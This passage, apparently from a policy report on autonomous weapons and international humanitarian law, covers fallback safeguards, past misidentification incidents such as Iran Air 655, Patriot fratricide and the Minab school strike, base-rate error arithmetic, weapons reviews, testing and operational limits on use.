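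The definitions matter in practice because of the type of target. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, describes Ukrainian strike drones that have a range of 30 to 200 kilometres, home in on targets semi-autonomously and resist jamming. Analysts counted 130 strikes by drones of this range on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. These vehicles are often trucks, like the ones the families were driving.

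Jamming used to provide a crude safeguard because drones that lost contact with their operators often crashed. A crash could still harm people nearby, but most attacks ended when human control ended. Drones that can guide themselves without a link remove this safeguard, so armies have to decide what should replace it.

### What the weapon should do without its operator

An army can programme a weapon to stop, destroy itself or fly home if it loses contact, or to stop after a fixed time whether or not the link works. Each of these fallbacks covers only some failures.

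| Fallback | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Self-deactivation | The weapon breaks off the attack and disarms | The fault that cut the link may also disable the mechanism, or the weapon may fall on someone |
| Self-destruction | The weapon explodes before it can strike a target | The blast or debris may hit people below |
| Time limit | The weapon stops searching when a preset time runs out | It may strike the wrong target before then |
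| Return | The weapon flies back to a chosen place | It may lose its way if the enemy also jams satellite navigation, or arrive armed among its own side |

A time limit is the simplest safeguard because it works without a link and doesn't require judging whether the link has failed. It also limits how outdated the forecast made at activation can become. But if families reach the road after half an hour, a one-hour limit won't protect them. Returning to base makes more sense for an expensive aircraft than for a cheap munition designed to fly one way, and the terrain matching that guides a drone to its target without GPS might also guide it home.

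Any fallback that responds to a lost link needs a rule for when the link counts as lost. Brief interruptions are common in war, so an army might programme the munition to start the fallback only after 10 seconds without a signal. The dive in the road attack took 6 seconds. If jamming began with the dive, the munition would strike before the fallback started. A limit of one second would fix that, but then the enemy could stop an attack with a short burst of jamming.

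The setting that best protects civilians would let a munition strike only while it kept receiving a signal from its operator. But the enemy could then stop every attack by jamming the signal, a weakness that armies in Ukraine have been trying to remove. Commanders therefore have the most reason to switch this setting off. An army could reduce the conflict between protecting civilians and resisting jamming by requiring a live link over roads and towns and allowing the weapon to continue without one only where civilians are absent.

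Older treaties contain similar safeguards. The ICRC points to a 1907 convention that required some sea mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them, and to the CCW's amended protocol on mines, with its measures to limit how long mines can work. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban only if, among other conditions, each submunition can both destroy and deactivate itself, so that one mechanism can fail without leaving a live explosive. Most states did not find such measures sufficient for mines triggered by people, and moved from limits to a complete ban in 1997.

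The history of mines supports the ICRC's view that fitting a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. An army still has to consider whether the mechanism would act in time over the particular road where it plans to use the weapon. That history does not show that fallbacks for autonomous weapons will fail, because a mine can lie in the ground for years, while a munition flies for an hour.

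### When waiting costs lives

Militaries reply that human delay can also kill. Suppose a warship's radar detects an incoming missile 12 seconds before impact, and the ship's gun must open fire at least 5 seconds before impact to have a good chance of destroying it. A crew member who had to approve the shot would have 7 seconds to do so. Someone who needed 11 seconds, like the munition's operator, would approve it 4 seconds too late, and people on the ship could die.

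Some attacks leave no time for a human to respond. A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres away can arrive in about half a second, which is less than the fastest average response time in the driving studies. Active protection systems are built to shoot down such rockets. At that range, a supervisor could prevent the system from firing only by switching it off beforehand, for instance when people are walking beside the tank.

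The argument for speed is strong in missile defence, because the threat cannot be delayed and almost anything that fits the target profile is a lawful target. It is weaker for a munition searching a road, which can often circle while the operator takes a second look. An exception is a rocket launcher about to fire at a town, where another half minute of circling could lead to deaths. But a commander who already knows about the launcher can often aim a weapon at it directly. A commander who does not know what is on the road has a weaker case for skipping the second look, because the vehicle that gets away may be civilian.

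## What have real incidents shown?

Investigators have reconstructed, sometimes to the second, how crews using highly automated weapons misjudged a situation and killed the wrong people. They have established far less about weapons that chose their own targets. People decided to fire at an Iranian airliner in 1988, at a British Tornado in 2003, and at a building in Minab in 2026 that turned out to be a school. In Libya in 2020, drones may have attacked without a human decision, but nobody has shown publicly that they did.

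### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to join the battle, and the captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire.

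The ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data on the aircraft, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Aegis could track an aircraft's position, speed and altitude but could not identify its type, so the crew had to interpret the track. People judged what the aircraft was and gave the order to fire, so Aegis did not act as an autonomous weapon.

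The F-14 identification came from a single reading, on one console, of a code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The operator had set the console to interrogate the area around the airfield, and the setting did not follow a moving aircraft unless someone changed it by hand. The code may therefore have come from a military plane on the ground. Later, a sailor reported with growing agitation that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing and the sailor's own display would have shown that. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking his own display, and the large screen the captain was watching could not show live altitude.

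A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people convinced of a story may reject data that do not fit it. The sailor was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and attacking aircraft often descend.

The crew had 7 minutes and 5 seconds between detecting the airliner and deciding to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, but was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, he declined his adviser's request to fire because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Waiting was sensible, but the new information he then received included the false report that the aircraft was descending, and he had less than a minute left to decide.

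General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this, because the aircraft was also flying straight at the ship and ignoring radio warnings. Both thought the captain had acted properly given what he knew. Crist censured the adviser, but the defense secretary had the censure withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* objected that at least one other US ship nearby had interpreted the same information correctly. The objection is strong, at least against the adviser, who needed only a glance to discover the mistake.

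Although the computer's data were right, letting it decide whether to fire might not have prevented the shootdown. Accurate altitude would not have revealed that the aircraft was an airliner. Crowe noted that without the F-14 identification, the crew would still have labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile". Software programmed to fire at anything with that label could have killed the same 290 people.

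### Patriot missiles, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army battery in Kuwait fired a Patriot air-defence missile at a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the display showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and received no reply. The Patriot crew then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

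The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The British board of inquiry concluded in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

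The board also criticised the criteria the weapon used to identify targets, in effect its target profile. Its programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado did not reply because its identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. A simpler set of identification codes might still have helped, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Although a person launched the missile, the board listed "autonomous" operation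 among the contributing factors, by which it meant the battery's isolation from headquarters.

A second Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the software classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board did not explain in its public summary whether a person or the software launched the missile that hit the F/A-18, and its full report is classified.

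A fairly accurate system can still make a large share of its attacks on the wrong targets when real targets are rare. Suppose a system's software and crew together mistook only one friendly sortie in 20,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, they would shoot at about two friendly aircraft. If they also engaged nine real missiles, two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, would be mistakes. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory study, reports those totals for American Patriot units. A munition searching a road full of civilian traffic for a few military trucks would have the same problem.

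Hawley also found that a series of earlier tests had shown that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft. The army did not fully correct the fault in software upgrades, and operators' training did not cover it, which is partly why crews trusted the system.

Neither loss violated the rule of distinction, because the victims were not civilians. But the same combination of a transponder that isn't transmitting and an overly broad target profile could lead a system to shoot down an airliner.

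### The Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, described a 2020 offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers and attacked them remotely. Its examples of such systems were the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target, and other loitering munitions. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

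The Panel's account did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. It gave no date, place or number for attacks by the drone, and its use of "or" means that remotely piloted aircraft may have made all the attacks. A drone programmed to work without a connection may still have had one when it attacked. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the Panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed people.

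Many news outlets went further. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an ICRC teaching case by Rešlová, reproduces a more careful article from The Verge. Even that article said Haftar's forces had suffered "significant casualties", whereas the Panel had used those words about the forces' air-defence systems.

The Panel's evidence that the drones were autonomous is hard to assess. The Panel listed confidential military sources, UN mission reports, published analyses and social media for its account of the changing war, so it may have known more than it published. But Theatrum Belli, a French defence site, points out that the experts worked mostly from a distance because of the fighting and the pandemic. It argues that they could hardly have established that the drones were fully autonomous without intercepted radio signals.

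The Turkish side denied the account. The EurAsian Times reported STM's chief executive as saying that an operator presses the button and can cancel until the drone attacks. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* says that a Turkish official, Demir, also ruled out autonomous attacks because Turkey's armed forces have a clear procedure for the final order. Both had an interest in denying the account. STM's own marketing, quoted by The Verge, described onboard learning algorithms for responding to targets, including people. The chief executive also acknowledged that the software can tell humans, animals and vehicles apart, which is a large part of what a drone would need to select targets by itself.

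Even if the drones did attack autonomously, the Panel's account would not establish a violation. Retreating soldiers remain lawful targets unless they are *hors de combat*. The account does not cover whether any of them tried to surrender, or whether a Kargu-2 could have recognised the attempt.

### Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan

There are many reports from more recent wars, but they rarely describe a single strike in enough detail to classify it. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, a Reuters report (Le Poidevin, 2026), mentions the use of AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch wrote of growing reports that autonomous weapons were already on the battlefield, but neither source describes an individual case.

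To confirm an autonomous engagement, an investigator would need to know what the weapon hit and that no person had chosen that target. Accounts of Ukraine's drones tend to give only one of these facts.

| Account | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| LB.ua on the Bumblebee drone | It can fly without a pilot, and its software helps it pick out a target | Whether it did so in a particular strike |
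| Ukraine's defence ministry on long-range drones | Software identifies military equipment near the target | Whether a person had already chosen the object |
| Analysts' count for May 2026, cited by RSIS | 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles | Who or what selected each vehicle |
| Le Poidevin on Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza | Use of semi-autonomous weapons | Which weapons, where and against whom |

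The first two accounts rely on descriptions of what the systems can do, from or about parties with reasons to advertise those capabilities. They make it plausible that autonomous engagements have occurred in Ukraine, but they don't confirm one. Lavender, the best-known system used in Gaza, recommended targets for officers to approve, so it is decision-support software rather than an autonomous weapon.

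The shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that few have occurred, because armies keep their logs secret and survivors of a drone attack cannot tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to a CNN story carried by the television station KEYT. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the death toll at 175 or more, most of them children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) put the number of children killed at about 120, while the Afghan news agency Khaama Press (2026) put it at 268.

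A preliminary US military investigation found that the United States had fired the missile, a Tomahawk, by mistake, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. Officers at Central Command had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that it was walled off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016, and the school later had its own website, according to Air Force Times. The data may therefore have been about ten years out of date, while the image in the road example was 40 minutes old.

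The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated prompts to recheck old intelligence. The prompts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already concluded in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If CNN's sources are right, that conclusion is hard to dispute, because officials had been told to recheck the intelligence.

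The role of AI is less clear. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven, a targeting and intelligence platform built by Palantir, had helped to identify the school as a target. Newsweek reported that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that press accounts citing US officials blamed old intelligence, a failure to heed warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. A rate of 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because staff can prepare many targets in parallel and long in advance.

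The Pentagon has been slow to publish its findings on the Iran school strike. Investigators sent them to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the delay came from a need to examine failures going back years. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither formally released findings nor directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026). On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In September, Khaama Press relayed a Bloomberg report that the internal investigation had found a series of failures, including outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

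In the Minab strike, officers chose the coordinates with at most some help from software, so no autonomous weapon was involved. The case therefore doesn't show how well autonomous weapons distinguish schools from bases, or whether operators can stop one in time. It does show that a human decision gives little protection when it relies on a record nobody has checked. An army that used the same record to set an autonomous weapon's search area would start with the same mistake. Whether the weapon then attacked would depend on its target profile. For example, a weapon limited to warships might have found no matching target at the school.

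Nor does Minab fit the usual story of automation bias. If CNN's account is correct, the platform's alerts were right and people overrode them.

### What the cases have in common

In all three cases where people are known to have made the decision, information that could have prevented the deaths was already available. The airliner's true altitude was on the adviser's display. The British board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Anyone looking for the school in Minab could have found its website. Getting existing information to the people deciding, in a form they could not easily overlook, would have helped more than better sensors.

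Both air-defence crews also treated the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility. The airliner did not answer radio warnings, and the Tornado did not answer an electronic challenge. But a pilot may fail to reply because the radio is tuned to another frequency, and a transponder may fail to reply because it is broken. Patriot's programmers had written this inference into the classification criteria, where the lack of a reply counted towards identifying a target as a missile. A weapon that selected its own targets could apply such a rule without anyone there to consider whether the equipment was broken.

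Shortage of time explains only some of these incidents. It mattered greatly on the Vincennes and in Kuwait, where people had about a minute. But the planners of the Minab strike were using information that had gone uncorrected for years. Extra time protects civilians only if someone uses it to recheck the information behind an attack.

### Why there is no reliable rate of violations

The Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is calculated per engagement or per friendly sortie. Two mistaken engagements are 18% of the 11 engagements but about 0.005% of the 41,000 friendly sorties. Both figures are correct, but neither is a rate of IHL violations.

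Even these basic numbers are missing for autonomous weapons. Researchers would need to know how often armed forces activated the weapons, how many strikes followed, what each strike hit, and what the people responsible could have foreseen. They would also have to decide whether to include landmines, which could make up most of the total.

The incidents that get a thorough public investigation are also unusual. Shooting down an airliner or an ally's aircraft attracts attention that destroying a truck on a rural road may not. Nobody counts the strikes that an operator stopped in time, so we can't tell from the record how often supervision works either.

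### Why autonomy is hard to prove afterwards

If a drone has both manual and autonomous modes, its wreckage may not show which one was used. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". The difference is in the software settings and in which commands, if any, someone sent. A weapon that explodes on impact may destroy its own record of both.

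Investigators of the earlier cases had much better evidence than the Libya panel, which had no comparable access to the drones' controllers. Those who investigated the Vincennes compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The British board had the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage, as well as witness statements that the US Army shared. Even so, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to identify the exact causes of the Patriot incidents.

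Radio intercepts could show that a drone had no link to its operator when it struck, but not prove that it chose its own target. A pilot might have selected the target before jamming cut the link, so an investigator would also need to establish what happened before the signal was lost. A working link would not prove that a person chose the target either, because a drone's software can select a target while the drone sends video to an operator.

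The remaining evidence is the weapon's logs and its operators' testimony, which the party under suspicion usually controls. According to Human Rights Watch, states in the talks on autonomous weapons removed a reference to traceability from the text they adopted in September 2026.

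## How is the risk assessed?

Without a reliable record of past violations, armed forces have to estimate the risk of an autonomous weapon from tests and from what they know about the place where they plan to use it. An unlawful strike on a civilian truck usually involves four things:

1. The truck comes within the weapon's reach while the weapon is searching.
2. The weapon treats the truck as a target.
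3. Nobody stops the strike in time.
4. Someone has breached a legal duty.

An assessor can try to put a number on the first three. Whether someone breached a duty is a legal judgement.

### Meeting a civilian vehicle

Suppose civilian trucks that resemble the target reach the road at an average rate of 0.1 an hour, or one every ten hours. If they arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance that the weapon meets at least one is:

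chance = 1 − e^(−λT)

Here λ is the hourly rate, T is the length of the search in hours, and e is about 2.718. A half-hour search has a 5% chance of meeting at least one such truck, and a six-hour search has a 45% chance.

Families fleeing a town do not arrive independently or at a steady rate. Suppose the same average came from groups of six trucks, with one group every 60 hours. The chance of meeting any trucks in six hours would fall to about 10%, but any encounter would involve six trucks. The rate could also jump from 0.1 to 20 trucks an hour when people start to leave, perhaps because of the offensive the weapon is supporting, and a planner using last week's traffic counts would miss the increase.

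### Mistaking it for a target

Suppose 10 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles pass during a search. The weapon correctly matches 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly matches 1% of the civilian ones. On average, it will make 9.5 correct matches and 10 wrong ones, so slightly more than half of the vehicles it matches will be civilian.

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this software as 99% accurate, because it classifies about 1,000 of the 1,010 vehicles correctly. The Patriot crews in 2003 had the same problem, because there were only a few enemy missiles among thousands of friendly flights.

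If only 100 civilian vehicles used the road, the same weapon would make one wrong match for every 9.5 correct ones. A commander therefore can't interpret a false-match rate without an estimate of the traffic. For 95% of the matches on the busy road to be correct, the false-match rate would have to fall to 0.05%, a twentieth of its current value.

### Why the chances cannot simply be multiplied

If an operator stopped 80% of the ten wrong matches, two civilian vehicles would be hit. This calculation works only if the 80% comes from similar wrong matches in similar conditions. Multiplying general averages can be badly misleading, because whatever causes the weapon's error often confuses the operator too.

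Suppose half of all days are foggy, and fog makes both the software and the operator less reliable:

| | Clear days | Foggy days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon wrongly matches a civilian truck | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| The operator fails to stop a wrong match | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Both happen to the same truck | 0.2% | 16.2% | 8.2% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 5%, but the true figure is 8.2%. Nearly all the danger is on foggy days, which an average conceals.

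Fog is only one possible cause of errors shared by the software and the operator. The families' trucks were about the same size and shape as the troop carriers, which could mislead the software and then the operator looking at the same image. A human check adds less protection than it seems to when the person's only evidence comes from the weapon.

Even perfect figures for these chances would not determine whether an attack was lawful. Two identical strikes on a civilian truck can differ legally if only one of the commanders could have foreseen the truck. The ICRC argues that the definitions of a combatant and a military objective depend on context and values, and cannot be reduced entirely to a formula. An attack can also be unlawful without harming a civilian. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it, so in its view the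 commander would be in breach even if no civilian drove past.

The estimates still matter legally, because they help to determine what the commander could foresee.

### The weapons review

The first formal check is usually the weapons review, in which a state examines whether the law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires this review when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state reviews its own weapon, normally through government lawyers who depend on engineers and military specialists for the facts.

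Reviewers assess the weapon's normal or expected use rather than each future attack. They ask, for example, whether users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. A loitering munition might pass review because the army expects to use it against armoured vehicles in empty desert, but a commander might later send it over a road full of civilian trucks. Reviewers can reduce that danger by approving the weapon only for certain targets and places, but only if commanders receive those conditions and follow them.

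States outside the Protocol must carry out reviews only if customary law requires them. *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review* (Buchan, 2026) examines whether it does. The ICRC considers reviews critical for every state, because any armed force needs to know whether it can use its weapons lawfully.

Artificial intelligence makes legal reviews harder. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* explains that a reviewer must be able to foresee a system's effects, but that AI performance can be unreliable and hard to evaluate, particularly when nobody can see how a machine-learning system reached its output. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) adds that AI is a set of techniques with many military uses, so reviewers may have to look beyond the rules on weapons. For instance, they may need to consider human rights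 law if an army might use a system outside armed conflict.

The timing of a review also affects how easily it can change a weapon's design. A UNODA notice for a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute briefing describes procurement as the stage at which states specify how people will interact with a weapon, conduct legal reviews and check that the system works. It also says that states are changing their procurement to adopt military AI faster. A reviewer who first sees a munition when the contract is ready to sign will find it hard to insist on a different abort link.

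The ICRC thinks a rigorous review should already stop unacceptable weapons and restrict others, but it does not consider reviews a substitute for international limits. States disagree about what existing law requires, so two governments could review the same munition competently and reach opposite conclusions.

### Testing the weapon and its operators

Reviewers rely on tests, which manufacturers and military test units usually carry out. Showing that an error is rare takes many trials. If a weapon's true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials would be 0.999^n, which falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. Testers who see no errors in about 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If they see one error, they need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

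The trials must be independent. Three thousand frames from one video of the same truck come closer to one trial than to 3,000.

The result also holds only for the conditions tested. Day and night, four kinds of weather and three levels of traffic make 24 combinations, and proving the same error rate separately for each would take about 72,000 error-free trials. Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce, on average, one wrong match among the 1,000 civilian vehicles on the busy road.

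*Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*, Digital Watch's report of an expert meeting, cites a speaker named Hagström, who said that autonomous systems soon become unpredictable outside their "design space", the context their makers intended. Hagström considered perfect predictability impossible and stressed the importance of extensive testing and competent operators.

Testing the operators needs fewer trials in principle. To show with 95% confidence that operators stop more than nine in ten wrong matches in time, testers need to see them stop all of 29 independent wrong matches. But if only one match in 100 is wrong, operators would have to review about 2,900 matches to encounter 29 wrong ones. Testers could save time by adding more errors, but people who expect errors are more alert than people who have just seen fifty correct matches, so the test may overstate how well operators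 will perform in use.

Tests of whether operators can abort attacks should use the real display and radio delay, and the number of munitions each operator will supervise in combat. They should count an abort as successful only if it takes effect in time.

Simulation is the obvious way to reduce the cost, but people disagree about how much it can prove. In comments on the negotiating text, Stop Killer Robots warned that realistic simulations can indicate the behaviour only of simpler, deterministic weapons, which respond to the same input in the same way every time. It said testers could not reliably assess more complex systems with simulations. According to a United Nations transcript of the September 2026 talks, Australia wanted the word "realistic" restored to the text because realistic simulations help give confidence in a system and inform human judgement.

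Simulations are a useful, inexpensive way to find important faults, such as a munition attacking a farm truck. Runs without failures are weaker evidence, because they cover only situations that somebody thought to include. If nobody simulated families fleeing in trucks shaped like troop carriers, a million successful runs would not show how the weapon would respond to them.

### The legal assessment before a mission

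A commander, usually advised by lawyers and intelligence staff, has to decide whether the weapon is suitable for a particular attack. Unlike the weapons review, which covers expected use in general, this assessment covers a specific place and time, such as one road on one afternoon. It includes the traffic calculations because tests at a range cannot show how many civilian vehicles will use the road.

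The commander also needs to know how the sensors work and what could interfere with them. The ICRC compares this with a laser-guided bomb, which an attacker cannot use responsibly without knowing how a smokescreen affects its guidance. The assessment can fail because the intelligence is old, because nobody passed on a test result, or because the commander considered only the most likely strike and not the others the weapon could make.

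The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has published fictional scenarios for practising such assessments. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes attacks on land, at sea and in the air. There are 29 scenarios for a war between two states, and a separate volume covers a war between a state and an armed group. Users choose a scenario and a way to use an autonomous weapon, work through the legal questions, then change the conditions and see whether their answers change. They can base the exercise on a real weapon, or start from what the law requires and work out what a weapon would need to be able to do.

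One scenario, Land-102, closely resembles the attack on the road. The state of Beta supplies its front line through a farming area with villages, canals and narrow roads, where some civilians are still driving despite advice to evacuate. Its enemy, Alpha, expects a convoy of two armoured vehicles, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One commercial vehicle carries special munitions or air-defence parts, but Alpha does not know which. Alpha wants to strike at a canal bridge before the convoy reaches a more populated area. Its surveillance keeps losing the convoy among the civilian traffic, and cloud will soon make the sensors less reliable.

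Persi Paoli and colleagues supply the questions but deliberately no legal conclusions. The answers below are one way of working through them.

**Distinction.** The users first ask what the weapon will treat as a target, such as the whole convoy, the armoured vehicles or the road. Armoured vehicles are the easiest choice because their shape is a strong sign that they are military. Alpha cannot write a useful target profile for the commercial vehicle, since only its cargo distinguishes it from the vehicles around it. If Alpha has positively identified that vehicle, as in a more favourable version of the scenario, a person could aim a weapon at it directly. The users must also ask whether the weapon would recognise that a crew was surrendering or wounded.

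As a precaution, Alpha has to decide what the weapon should do if it loses contact or if cloud degrades its sensors. Breaking off the attack is safer for civilians. Alpha must also compare the advantage of destroying the convoy with that of denying Beta the road. Denying the road might achieve enough with less danger to the people driving on it.

Civilian cars might reach the bridge at the same time as the armoured vehicles, and damage to the bridge could cut villagers off from the other side. To assess proportionality, users therefore ask whether the weapon can confirm, immediately before the strike, that the earlier assessment of civilian harm still holds. If it cannot, a person must confirm this, or Alpha must exclude the bridge from the search area.

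Alpha already has an armoured battalion west of the corridor with authority to attack. If the battalion's crews had a better view of the vehicles than the munition's sensors provided, Alpha would need a good reason to choose the munition instead.

On these facts, an autonomous weapon limited to the armoured escorts might be lawful if civilian traffic stays clear of the bridge. Sending one to find the valuable commercial vehicle would be very hard to justify. Waiting may not be safer, because the convoy may disperse among more civilians after the bridge.

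The exercise shows which facts an answer depends on and requires lawyers, operators and engineers to discuss the same attack. It doesn't produce a probability, and a team could reassure itself by choosing only favourable conditions. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend starting with the basic scenario and adding complications gradually. UNIDIR scheduled four workshops using the scenarios for delegates at the GGE's August–September 2026 session.

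### Monitoring during use

Once the weapon is active, its operator monitors individual target matches in the time left before the weapon can no longer break off its attack. Someone should also monitor whether the assumptions behind the mission still hold.

Suppose the planners expected 0.1 civilian lookalikes an hour, and the operator sees three in the first half hour. If the estimate were right and the trucks appeared independently of each other, three or more would appear in the first half hour of only about one in 50,000 searches. The estimate is almost certainly wrong, and the operator has good reason to suspend the search even if the weapon has matched none of the three. An operator told only to check matches might let the search continue.

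A sudden increase in matches is another warning. If five military vehicles were expected from intelligence and the weapon reports twenty matches, either the intelligence or the target profile needs checking. A headquarters officer may notice this sooner than an operator who is busy with one video feed. Both people depend on the weapon sending back enough information, and neither will see a civilian vehicle that the sensors have missed.

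The weapon might also monitor itself. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what would allow it to detect that its own performance had degraded, and how it would then respond. Software can detect a dirty lens or a weak signal fairly easily, but detecting that it has misidentified a truck with high confidence is much harder.

### Investigation after use

Armed forces normally investigate their own strikes, sometimes under pressure from outside bodies. An investigation can establish whether anyone broke the law and also correct the estimates for the next mission. For example, planners might have assumed a false-match rate of 1% on a road where it was actually 4%.

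Investigators who look only at strikes that killed civilians will miss most of this information. If operators stopped 40 wrong matches in a month and no civilian was harmed, the casualty record would show none of the weapon's 40 mistakes. Those mistakes could have led to deaths if an operator had been tired or a link had been jammed. Armies should therefore also examine aborted strikes and a sample of the apparently successful ones.

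Investigating alleged violations requires good records. Persi Paoli and colleagues therefore ask how the deploying state will document which targets the weapon prioritized. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to develop common good practices for auditing, post-action review, testing and legal reviews.

The findings also have to reach the people who can act on them. The army already had the Patriot test results it needed before the war in Iraq but neglected them, and more testing would not have helped much if it had neglected those results too.

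### How operational limits reduce the risk

Commanders can lower several of these chances without changing the weapon's software, by restricting how they use it.

| Limit | What it lowers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | The chance that a civilian object matches the target profile | The weapon may misread its sensors, or civilians may be close to a lawful target |
| Area | The chance of meeting civilians, and the amount of ground that planners must assess | Civilians may enter the area after activation |
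| Duration | The chance of meeting civilians, and the age of the information behind the attack | A civilian vehicle may arrive in the first minute |
| Number of engagements | The harm from a repeated mistake | The first strike may be the mistake |

Limits on search time and the number of engagements reduce the total number of wrong strikes, but they don't necessarily make each strike more accurate. If the mix of traffic stays the same, a weapon that searches for less time encounters fewer military vehicles as well as fewer civilian ones. A munition that can strike only once cannot hit ten civilian vehicles on the busy road, but its first match still has about a 51% chance of being wrong.

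Limits on targets can improve that proportion. In an example from the ICRC, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and movement of a type of enemy submarine. By contrast, a weapon set to attack utility trucks that soldiers have repurposed could easily strike similar trucks carrying civilians. If a narrower profile cut false matches on the busy road from 1% to 0.1%, the weapon would make one wrong match instead of ten.

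The effect of limiting the area depends on its shape and on how people move through it. Halving an area of scattered farms could roughly halve the number of civilian vehicles in it. Halving a stretch of road might not, because most of the same trucks would still drive through the shorter stretch. But they would spend less time within the weapon's reach, and planners could choose a stretch away from villages and junctions. The ICRC would go further and allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, which would keep the chance of the weapon encountering any close to zero as long as none entered the area.

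Limits also help the operator, because a small area is easier to watch and a weapon that must stop after one strike gives the operator time to examine the result before activating it again. The operator could then notice a faulty target profile before it causes a second death.

An army can lose much of the benefit of short searches by repeating them. If traffic is steady, twelve half-hour searches carry the same 45% chance as one six-hour search of meeting at least one civilian truck that resembles the target. The shorter searches are safer only if someone checks the road again before each launch and is prepared to call it off.

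### When the weapon or the conditions change

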